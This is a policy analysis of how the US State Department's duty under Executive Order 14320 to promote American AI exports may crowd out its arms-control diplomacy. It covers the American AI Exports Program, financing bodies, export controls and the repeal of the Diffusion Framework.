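# The US State Department's Duty to Promote AI Exports and Its Effect on AI Arms Control

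## The State Department's two roles in AI: selling technology and limiting weapons

The United States Department of State, which conducts the country's foreign relations, has two roles in artificial intelligence (AI). It helps American companies sell chips, computing services and AI models to foreign buyers. It also negotiates with other governments over weapons, and since 2023 those negotiations have included the military use of AI. President Donald Trump expanded the department's sales role in July 2025 by signing Executive Order 14320, which put it in charge of a strategy for AI exports. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* described the order's purpose as expanding the international reach of American AI. The question since then has been whether promoting AI exports interferes with the department's work on arms control.

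Export promotion is government help for domestic firms that sell abroad. For example, an ambassador might lobby a foreign ministry for an American bidder, a federal lender might offer the buyer a loan, or diplomats might press a government to drop a rule that keeps the bidder out. Officials now often call this commercial diplomacy. In November 2026, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Trump Administration Is Betting on Commercial Diplomacy* (2026), the State Department was about to name the first winners of a $500 million competition for critical minerals and commercial diplomacy in Africa. The US embassy in Jordan had just opened a $50 million fund for deals between the two countries, and a similar competition for Egypt was worth $100 million.

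Restraint diplomacy is the other job: negotiating with other states over limits on how anyone builds, uses or spreads a technology.

### Who sells and who negotiates

Each job has its own under secretary, a rank just below the deputy secretaries. Jacob Helberg is Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, according to IANS's *Top US economic diplomat Helberg in New Delhi* (2026), a report on his arrival in India on 6 December. The notice for *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026), a February hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, uses a longer title, Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and Environment. Helberg also runs Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. Thomas DiNanno is Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. The June list of appointments from the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, includes both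 men in these posts (AFSA, 2026).

The two roles are less separate than the titles suggest. In a March statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) described a portfolio of five bureaus and three offices. Its Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation handles talks with other nuclear powers and supports the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The same bureau negotiates the agreements under which American companies sell civil nuclear technology, and DiNanno told the senators that the resulting deals would be "lucrative for U.S. nuclear industries and American workers". The Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, also in the portfolio, oversees arms sales. Foreign buyers can get some items only from the US government and not directly from a manufacturer, and over the previous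 year the bureau had cut the list of these items from more than 125 to 87.

By 2019, the State Department had already put one person in charge of both arms transfers and negotiating arms-control agreements, according to its official description, *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*. So one under secretary has had to weigh sales against limits for nuclear technology and weapons. But Helberg has the main job of selling AI, so a conflict between sales and limits would have to go up to Secretary of State Marco Rubio or the White House.

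DiNanno is responsible for part of the State Department's AI work through the new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The bureau leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security, which DiNanno says includes promoting American AI security "as the international gold standard" and punishing adversaries for malicious use of AI. The first task resembles marketing American AI. Nothing in the statement concerned limits on American AI.

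Official documents have used the term "Super Intelligence" since September 2026 because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to adopt it. He told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology seem "fake" (Lee, 2026, *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*). Legal definitions did not change (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). A State Department cable then extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

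### Treaties, pledges and export controls

Governments can restrain a technology in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to agree and in how firmly the agreement binds them.

A treaty binds its parties under international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Legis1 (2026), a news site that covers Congress, called it the last binding limit on the two arsenals. Most nuclear arms control has consisted of legal agreements between two states, and Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025) points out that a multilateral agreement would be unprecedented. This makes a treaty on AI look difficult, because dozens of countries are building the technology.

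A political declaration is a public promise without legal force. In 2023 the United States led one on military AI. According to AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, endorsing states believe they should test their military AI rigorously and be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Nearly every such measure in the text is phrased with "should". *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the document as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation. More than 50 countries had signed on by then, presumably in part because the declaration has no legal force.

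Confidence-building measures make it less likely that one side will misread the other, but they don't directly limit weapons. The classic example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. For AI, a country might promise to notify a rival when one of its autonomous systems malfunctions near the rival's forces.

Export controls are legal limits on which goods, software or services may go to which foreign users. In October 2022, for instance, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Commerce administers most of the controls on AI technology, while State mainly tries to persuade other governments to help. DiNanno's bureaus issued over 100 demarches, or formal diplomatic requests, to stop shipments that would have aided foreign missile programmes.

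An export control differs from the other three because a government can impose it on others unilaterally, without giving up any of its own weapons or research. A government could therefore tighten its export controls and abandon restraint diplomacy in the same year. A tally of "restrictions on AI" that combined the two would not show the change.

### What arms-control officials could offer AI safety advocates

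AI safety advocates want governments to constrain the most capable AI systems because of the harm they could do. Some calls for limits now come from inside AI companies. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without any constraint. Before a summit between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS wrote that leaders of top AI labs had called for urgent and coordinated pacing of frontier AI. They expected the summit to disappoint those leaders and argued that AI agreements between the two countries would need verification rather than trust.

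The most obvious thing arms-control officials have to offer is experience with verification, which means checking that the other side is doing what it promised. They have had to settle what an inspector may see, what counts as a breach and what happens after one. The State Department still does some of this work. DiNanno credited the Bureau of Emerging Threats with a recent inspection of China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica to check compliance with the Antarctic Treaty, the first such American visit to the station since 2012. This experience would carry over better to chips and data centres, which inspectors can physically examine, than to trained AI models, which are files that can be copied without leaving anything for an inspector to see.

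The same officials are used to talking to rivals. This matters because an agreement among friendly democracies would leave out China, the country that American opponents of AI limits mention first. DiNanno told the Senate that State was engaging with other nuclear powers on strategic stability. In December, the Arms Control Association's magazine published a news item on coming talks between China, Russia and the United States about nuclear risk, in the same issue as *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026). State's arms-control staff also handle agreements on other technologies that can kill many people, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. Trump has called for an AI system to verify that convention, and DiNanno promised it "in the very near term".

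People who work on nuclear danger have started to include AI in their work. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026) discusses the use of AI in nuclear weapons operations. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, has also written for CNAS that AI is moving too fast for Washington or Beijing to believe that competition alone is a strategy.

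All this reflects what might be called an arms-control identity, the view among officials and outsiders that part of State's job is to reduce the danger from weapons through agreements, including with rivals. This identity comes partly from the department's institutional history. The under secretary's office dates from late 1999, when State absorbed the independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the president made its head a senior independent adviser on nuclear issues.

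It is less clear whether DiNanno, who holds the office now, shares the identity. DiNanno wants verifiable and enforceable agreements, as Scanlon and Egan do, but has also promised to reassess American participation in any agreement that constrains the United States or its interests. A limit on frontier AI would constrain the United States more than almost any other country. DiNanno's objection to New START also applies to AI with little change. The treaty left out China, which in DiNanno's view built up its own arsenal while Washington and Moscow were constrained. An advocate who brings State a plan for two countries to slow down will probably hear the same objection about a third. Still, DiNanno is objecting to badly drawn agreements, and has at least thought about what a good one would need.

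### Three forms of crowding out

Crowding out is the claim that export promotion reduces restraint diplomacy. Export promotion could do this by taking resources, reversing US positions or damaging US credibility, and each of these would leave different evidence. In every case, the evidence has to show that export promotion caused the decline, because restraint diplomacy could also shrink under a president who dislikes it, even without any exports.

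Arms control at State has certainly lost resources. Legis1 put the staff cut across DiNanno's bureaus at roughly 22 per cent. Current and former officials expected the merger of the arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus to reduce the government's capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. By December 2026 the association was saying that the government had lost capacity, including trained personnel and the ability to prepare for negotiations. DiNanno disagrees, at least about the merger, and says that two bureaus that were often at odds now work together. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment was alarmed by the proposed staff cuts but not worried about the new structure of the arms-control office.

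A cut alone does not show that export promotion is crowding out arms control. Stronger evidence would be posts or funds moving from arms control to export work, or a secretary spending time on technology deals while negotiations wait. An embassy officer who used to raise military AI with the host government and now spends the week on data-centre contracts would be a small piece of evidence. So far, the visible competition for DiNanno's own time comes from counterterrorism and the campaign against drug cartels, which are now part of the portfolio. Money is probably the wrong measure anyway, because negotiation costs little and depends on experienced people. DiNanno's budget is $9.1 billion a year, but almost $9 billion of that is foreign assistance.

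A reversed position is easier to see. The United States votes against a text it used to support, refuses a signature it once gave, or sends its diplomats new instructions. This form of crowding out should be the best documented, because votes and signatures are public and instructions sometimes leak. The reason for a reversal is harder to establish. An instruction to oppose a text because it would hurt American vendors would be strong evidence that export promotion was the cause. So would a pattern in which Washington drops the limits that cost its companies sales and keeps the limits that don't. A reversal that came before July 2025 cannot be an effect of Executive Order 14320. DiNanno's promise to reassess any agreement that constrains the country covers warheads as much as software, which suggests that some reversals would have happened even if there were no exports to promote.

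Credibility is the hardest of the three to measure. If an American diplomat warns a government that Chinese AI is a security risk and then offers it American AI, the government has a reason to discount the warning, even if it is sound, and to discount the next American proposal for limits on military AI. Evidence of this effect would have to come from the partners. Officials might cite American commercial interests when they turn a proposal down, or a text might win more support when a country with little AI to sell puts it forward. But partners also have other reasons to distrust Washington. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026) found that the administration courted allies as economic partners while alienating them with tariffs and with talk of territory in Greenland and Canada. A Danish official might therefore stop listening to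 American advice on AI for reasons unrelated to exports.

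## The 2025 order that put State in charge of AI export strategy

On 23 July 2025, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14320, the White House also released its AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 100 policies for federal agencies. Roughly 16 of them, by the count in the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, are in Pillar III, which covers diplomacy and security. The plan lists State as one of five bodies that should help Commerce close export deals, whereas the order makes the Secretary of State responsible for the government-wide strategy for selling American AI. Under the order, Commerce runs the programme and chooses the products.

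### What Commerce selects

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, gave Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Commerce invites proposals from consortia, which are groups of companies that bid together. Each consortium has to offer a full-stack export package, meaning one that covers every layer of technology a buyer needs in order to run AI:

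1. Hardware and the infrastructure around it, including chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which collect, clean and prepare the data that models use.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or agriculture.

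A proposal must also identify target countries or regions, explain who would own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help the companies want. The Secretary of Commerce selects proposals after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. State can object to a package but cannot veto it.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, has said the packages have to be complete because governments in poorer countries struggle to find their way around the American technology industry, while Chinese companies sell them something simple and ready to use. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports his explanation and points out a tension in the policy. The administration wants allies to build on American technology, but a package that includes everything from the chips to the finished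 application leaves them little to build.

When Commerce asked for proposals in April 2026, it added defence to the list of example applications. A consortium could therefore offer military software to a foreign government with State's diplomatic backing. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists end uses and end users among the factors reviewers will consider, but not whether the buyer has endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI.

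### State's six duties

Section 4(c) of the order sets out State's duties. The broadest is to develop and execute a single federal strategy for promoting exports of American AI "technologies and standards". Standards are technical rules for how engineers build and test a system, and a country that adopts American ones gives American products an advantage because they already comply. Executing the strategy could be difficult for State because the order doesn't change other agencies' legal powers. For example, State can ask the Export-Import Bank to support a project, but it can't make the bank lend.

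The department must also arrange technical, financial and diplomatic support for the packages Commerce has chosen, so that buyers can start using them sooner. In practice, American embassies help sell these packages.

State's duty to coordinate American participation in multilateral initiatives covers only initiatives and partnerships "for AI deployment and export promotion". That would include a conference on bringing AI to hospitals in Africa, but not the REAIM summits, where governments discuss the responsible military use of AI. State can still send people to REAIM, but doing so would not help fulfil the order.

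Two of the duties concern other countries' laws. State must support partner countries in creating "pro-innovation" conditions for regulation, data and infrastructure, and analyse foreign rules that may make American products less competitive. The order doesn't define "pro-innovation", and its only test is whether the conditions are "conducive to the deployment of American AI systems". Helping a ministry write a clear data-protection law would probably qualify, and so might talking it out of an AI safety law.

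A country might require independent safety tests before anyone could release a powerful model there. Even if the rule applied equally to American and Chinese companies, it could delay American products, so State would have to count it as a possible barrier. The order contains no exception for rules that protect the public. This duty covers only analysis, but State later went further and told diplomats to oppose foreign AI rules.

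State's remaining duty is to work with the Small Business Administration to encourage investment in small American companies that develop AI or manufacture the hardware for it. This domestic task is unusual for a foreign ministry and has little bearing on arms control.

State could still support AI safety under the order, whose stated purposes include worldwide adoption of American "governance models" as well as American technology. If Congress or the president put strict limits on American AI companies, State could reasonably treat those limits as one of the models it is supposed to promote. How much restraint State promotes abroad would then depend mostly on how much the United States accepts at home. In July 2025 the United States accepted little, and the Action Plan opens with a chapter on removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

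### The 2019 law and the committee that had never met

Most of the legal framework is older than the order. In 2019 Congress passed the Championing American Business Through Diplomacy Act, which gave the Secretary of State "primary responsibility" for coordinating government support for American business abroad. The relevant section, the U.S. Code's *Whole-of-government coordination and consultation to support United States economic and business interests*, also required the president to create the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), which the Secretary of State chairs, with the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative as vice-chairs. Congress seems to have had mainly developing countries in mind, because it required the committee to produce a joint plan for all American capacity-building and technical assistance programmes.

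Trump's first administration never created the committee. President Joe Biden created it on 21 June 2024 through a short White House memorandum, *Establishment of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group* (2024), which contains nothing on AI. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Talks Update*, State's announcement at the time was about opportunities for American businesses and foreign investment in sectors vital to national security, with supply chains as one area of focus.

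In 2025 Trump gave responsibility for financing AI exports to the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), a committee that had not yet met. Rubio, who had co-sponsored the legislation behind it as a senator, chaired its first meeting on 15 July 2026, as The Tribune's *Rubio leads first meeting of Economic Diplomacy Action Group* reported. This was almost a year after the order and two weeks after Commerce had closed its first round of proposals. The delay suggests that the EDAG had little influence on the programme's first year, although the agencies can coordinate without a formal meeting. A State Department official described the committee's job as shaping American economic statecraft, including "American leadership in AI".

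The 2025 order added a strategy for a single technology. Under the 2019 law, a soybean exporter and a chip maker have about the same claim on an ambassador's attention, but the order puts AI companies ahead. Embassies already had to collect American companies' complaints about trade barriers. Now State also has to help foreign governments create rules that suit American AI.

### Loans, insurance and studies

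EDAG members must use their financing tools to support the selected packages, as far as the law permits. The order cites the statutes of three agencies, each of which funds something different.

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees private loans to them, repaying the lender if the buyer defaults. The Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can support projects abroad by buying shares, lending alongside private investors, or selling insurance against political risks such as a government seizing the property. The Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and for feasibility studies, which examine whether a proposed project would work.

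In 2025 EXIM was allowed up to $135 billion in outstanding loans and had used only $34.1 billion, according to IAPS. The DFC had a ceiling of $60 billion and about $11 billion left. IAPS doubted that these funds would add much to the total financing available to American technology companies, even if both agencies spent everything on AI. The money might still make a marginal project worth building, such as a data centre in a poor country, but it might also go to projects that need no help. Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) proposes judging support by whether it changes what happens, and warns that the programme could take credit for sales that companies would have made anyway.

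### A hypothetical data centre in Indonesia

To see where State enters the process, suppose an American cloud company wants to supply a data centre near Jakarta that an Indonesian telecoms company would own and use to run hospital software. The cloud company forms a consortium with an American chip designer, a data-labelling firm, a model developer, a cybersecurity firm and a maker of medical software. The example is invented, but its steps come from the order and from Commerce's call for proposals.

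The cloud company applies to Commerce in June 2026 as the "anchor member", which must be an American company without a foreign parent. It doesn't need a buyer yet, but it must describe the foreign competition in Indonesia, show how the sale would serve American interests and set out its security measures. The reviewers will presume the hardware is American enough if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from the United States. A company from a "country of concern", a legal category for adversaries such as China, cannot join the consortium or work for it as a subcontractor.

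Commerce checks that the application is complete and then reviews its substance, aiming to decide within 60 days. State first becomes involved during this review, as one of the departments Commerce consults. The call refers to the department as a whole, so officials in its arms-control bureaus could in principle comment on a package. An official who knew that a buyer was sharing technology with a foreign missile programme, for example, would have a reason to object. But Commerce makes the decision, and it judges the package by the national interest as the order defines it, which is largely American leadership in AI.

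If Commerce approves the package, it goes on a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. State's work is more visible from this point. The embassy in Jakarta might introduce the cloud company to the telecoms company and the health ministry. If an Indonesian rule required hospitals to keep patient data on locally owned servers, diplomats might ask for an exemption or help the two sides agree on safeguards. Just Security expects government involvement to be most useful in cases like this, where data rules or intellectual property concerns are blocking a promising deal. In many countries, though, a visible American government role may put buyers off.

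The consortium would also need an export licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce has required one since 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert them. A place on the menu may bring a faster review but doesn't guarantee a licence, so the government could advertise the package in Indonesia and then deny the licence for its chips.

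The American cloud company might avoid needing a licence by owning the data centre itself. The rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But an Indonesian government worried about depending on foreign technology would probably like this arrangement less.

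State has its clearest formal role in financing, because the Secretary of State chairs the committee that coordinates it. The Trade and Development Agency might pay for a study of the site's power supply. EXIM might lend the telecoms company the money for the servers, and the DFC might insure the investors against expropriation. Each agency applies its own lending rules and can refuse. If they all agree and Commerce grants the licence, the telecoms company signs the contract and construction begins.

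The process does include some restraint, since reviewers consider cybersecurity, the end users and the risk that chips will reach an adversary. IAPS argues that this risk falls sharply when American hardware runs only American models for agreed applications, which is a point in favour of selling complete packages. However, all these checks concern who gets the technology, and none of them limits what American companies may build or how capable the next model may be.

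### What Pillar III asks State to negotiate

The order is about exports and, unsurprisingly, contains nothing on arms control. A negotiating task is more likely to appear in Pillar III of the Action Plan, which is titled "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Four of the pillar's 16 recommendations name State, which leads or jointly leads three of them.

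One of these three is about international organisations. The plan objects that too many AI governance efforts at bodies including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. State and Commerce are to use the American position in such bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A limit on surveillance technology could meet this description, but a general limit on advanced AI would be less likely to, since it would slow innovation on purpose.

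The other two are about persuading allies to protect technology. State is to write a "technology diplomacy strategic plan for an AI global alliance", meant to get allies to adopt export controls like the American ones and stop supplying adversaries. State and Commerce are also to lead work on matching safeguards in areas such as basic research. If allies refuse to follow American controls, the plan suggests pressuring them with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods that other countries make with American technology, and with secondary tariffs, which would penalise a country for its dealings with a third one.

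This is the closest either document comes to restraint diplomacy. State would negotiate with other governments over who may have advanced chips and the machines that make them, and some of the skills involved, such as tracking shipments and agreeing on definitions, would carry over to an agreement on AI itself. But State would be negotiating with allies about denying technology to China, rather than with China about limits on both countries. The plan also recommends more agreements on controls among small groups of countries, so that the United States doesn't have to rely only on multilateral treaty bodies.

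Pillar III of the plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It gives the job of testing models for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at Commerce. The plan also recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers, and it calls work with allies on international adoption "essential". That work could have become a modest diplomatic project for State's experts on biological weapons, but none of the biosecurity recommendations gives the department a role.

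Neither document directs State to negotiate limits on AI, and neither forbids it. The order leaves the department's existing legal powers intact, so an arms-control official with the Secretary's support could still propose talks. The July 2025 instructions include six that an official working on exports could cite, but none that supports arms-control talks.

### The Diffusion Framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration had tried a different way of spreading American AI. On 15 January 2025, Commerce published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries. The framework also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the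 model. According to BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, the weights requirement applied only to certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

The goal of Biden's framework was similar to Trump's. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Biden's White House called it essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". But under the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, countries and companies would get the best chips and models if they accepted certain safety and security measures. American diplomats could have withheld that access from those that refused, whereas under Executive Order 14320 they can mostly just offer extra incentives, such as loans, insurance and introductions. IAPS described the new programme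 as in some ways an alternative to the framework, focused entirely on promotion.

Ending the framework removed a bargaining tool that a later administration might have used to seek restraint, although the framework was a unilateral export control and not itself restraint diplomacy. The framework had also caused diplomatic problems. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it argued that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to a statement quoted by Kharon, a research firm. Nvidia and other companies had also complained about the rule. An official trying to win the downgraded countries' support for limits on military AI might have welcomed the decision.

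This reversal came ten weeks before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. Both decisions seem to come from the same policy, because Commerce justified the reversal as a way to "maintain global AI dominance" and Trump justified the order in nearly the same words.

Formally repealing the rule took much longer. Commerce sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that the framework was still legally in effect, although Commerce had told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce did not rescind most of the framework, including the control on model weights, until 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced licences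 for Indonesia and the four other countries.

The November rule also requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The Trump administration was thus again restricting sales in some of the markets where it most wanted to compete with China. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and did not mention State. Rubio may still have been involved, since as of July he was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser.

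## The American AI Exports Program in operation

Commerce announced the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, the order's deadline, but companies could not yet apply. According to the law firm Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025), the launch consisted mainly of a website to connect American companies with foreign buyers and a request for information, in which an agency asks the public how to design a programme. The International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce agency in charge, asked for comments by 28 November. According to its *Press Releases* (2025), it extended the comment period on 17 November after requests from industry.

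Commerce announced the call for proposals on 16 March 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026) and accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June. It received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce who runs the department's overseas sales staff, told Congress in July that this was probably three times what officials had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

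Commerce had intended to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete, so even the last applicants should have had an answer by about 20 September. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that Commerce announced the first approvals on 16 November. The 33 approved proposals were led by 19 companies. India New England News (2026), in *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected*, named Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them. The number of approvals could grow, because unsuccessful applicants may revise and resubmit their proposals.

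### Who could apply, and how Commerce chose

All the packages in the first round came from "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that offer the full stack. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's own cloud architecture and includes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company can lead several teams at once.

Commerce planned to open applications on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal and supply only the layers it needs. A company with a buyer in Kenya for its hospital software but no chips to sell could apply this way.

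Foreign companies can also join consortia. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" may provide the AI models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. A French developer could provide the model in a package for France, for example, but not in one for Senegal. This gives American diplomats something to offer a government that wants its own companies to benefit, although Commerce makes the decision.

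The International Trade Administration told applicants that it would approve any proposal that served the national interest, after considering compliance with the rules, the goals of the executive order, national security risks and cybersecurity. It also said it would not score proposals by a formula or limit the number of winners. A proposal has a stronger case if buyers are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and American help could change their choice. But Commerce may approve a package for any foreign market, including one where American companies already dominate.

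### Financing and sales so far

Approval means a package can be offered to buyers, not that anyone has bought it. By early December 2026, neither Commerce nor EXIM appeared to have announced a loan, a guarantee or a signed contract for any of the 33 packages. This isn't surprising, since the first approvals had come less than three weeks earlier.

In May, Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) described an EXIM plan to insure or guarantee shorter purchases, such as cloud services and cybersecurity tools, and to lend directly for longer projects, such as data centres. EXIM then launched the plan as the ExportAI Initiative, which it now calls the ExportSI Initiative, and promised "potentially billions" in financing. The initiative offers faster processing and looser rules on American content for exports that Commerce has designated (EXIM). The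 looser rules matter because many American-designed AI chips are made in Taiwan. EXIM still requires a reasonable assurance that the borrower will repay.

The bank could finance this kind of project before the programme existed. In August 2025 EXIM (2025) approved a $66 million guarantee for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, with equipment from Cybastion, a small company in Washington. It presented the guarantee and another deal approved that day as a way to counter China's influence.

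The largest recent AI deal may also have little to do with the programme. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement with Qatar's government that would allow exports of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. It is unclear whether any of the 33 consortia will supply them. If the administration can arrange a sale of this size directly with a government, the programme probably matters more for smaller buyers and lesser-known sellers.

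### Security conditions

The security conditions are largely about ownership. An American owner must hold at least 51 per cent of the company behind a package's AI model, and no country of concern may have a stake in it. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may come from a foreign developer if an American company deploys and supports it, but not from a Chinese developer. Companies from countries of concern can't serve as local partners for installation or maintenance. Applicants must disclose any hardware from such companies, but it doesn't automatically disqualify the package.

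Applicants must also describe how they will protect the software and the buyer's data, and which American cybersecurity standards they will follow. The call lists two examples from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One is its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing risk. Applicants may use comparable standards if those suit the buyer's country better.

Several agencies do the checking, at different stages:

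| Stage | What they check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the package | Ownership, cybersecurity plans and plans for complying with export controls | Commerce, after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office |
| Export of advanced chips | Destination, end user and risk of diversion | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), with exporters and data centres vetting their own customers |
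| Export of military items | Whether the foreign buyer may have them | State |
| Federal financing | Ability to repay and the lender's own rules | EXIM or another agency |

The first check is mostly a review of promises, since a pre-set consortium may not know who its customers will be. In that case, Commerce accepts preliminary information, and serious scrutiny of a buyer has to wait for an actual sale. Even then, companies do much of the checking. The November chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Sellers therefore have to look for reasons not to make a sale, and they risk BIS penalties if they don't look hard enough.

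State has the most power over military items. It administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control exports of weapons and related technology. It could refuse a licence for a package's military software even after Commerce had approved the package. DiNanno's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs handles these licences. But much of the AI that an army might use is ordinary commercial software, which falls under Commerce's controls.

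The call for proposals doesn't require developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist attempts to shut them down, or to do any other safety testing. It also doesn't provide for inspections after the consortium has installed the system. Some supporters of AI safety hope to use export conditions to spread safety standards, but they would have to persuade Commerce to add such conditions.

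### How much of the work State does

Commerce does most of the programme's central work. Its National SI Center, which it called the National AI Center until the change in terminology, receives the proposals, and a Commerce team reviews them. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the office the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI. The office is separate from Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models.

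Commerce also leads the selling abroad, through the Foreign Commercial Service, whose officers work in American embassies and consulates. According to a bill in Congress, the Service has 207 officers in 80 posts, roughly a third of all American diplomatic posts. Where the Service has no one, State's economic officers do the job. Fogel told Congress that his offices covered about 95 per cent of the world economy, so State's officers work alone mainly in smaller markets and in consulates away from the main commercial office.

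A House hearing on 14 July 2026 examined the two departments' responsibilities, with testimony from Fogel and Caleb Orr, the Assistant Secretary of State for economic affairs (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *More Bang for the Buck*, 2026). Young Kim, who chairs the subcommittee on East Asia, said that the burden often fell on State's economic officers, "who lack dedicated training" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks*). She also complained that American tools for helping business were spread across agencies and that embassies used them unevenly. According to IANS, Fogel reported on the AI programme, while Orr talked mainly about critical minerals, on which State had signed more than 28 agreements. This fits the division of labour in the call for proposals, even though the executive order makes State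 responsible for the overall strategy.

Congress might change this division by moving the Foreign Commercial Service back to the State Department, where it belonged until a reorganisation that began in 1979. House members debated the move in April 2026, according to Govly's *Helping American Businesses Win Abroad* (2026), a summary of an earlier hearing. Kim said at that hearing that commercial diplomacy no longer merely supported foreign policy but "is foreign policy" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Young Kim Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). The move would give the Secretary of State about 200 people whose main job is to help companies sell.

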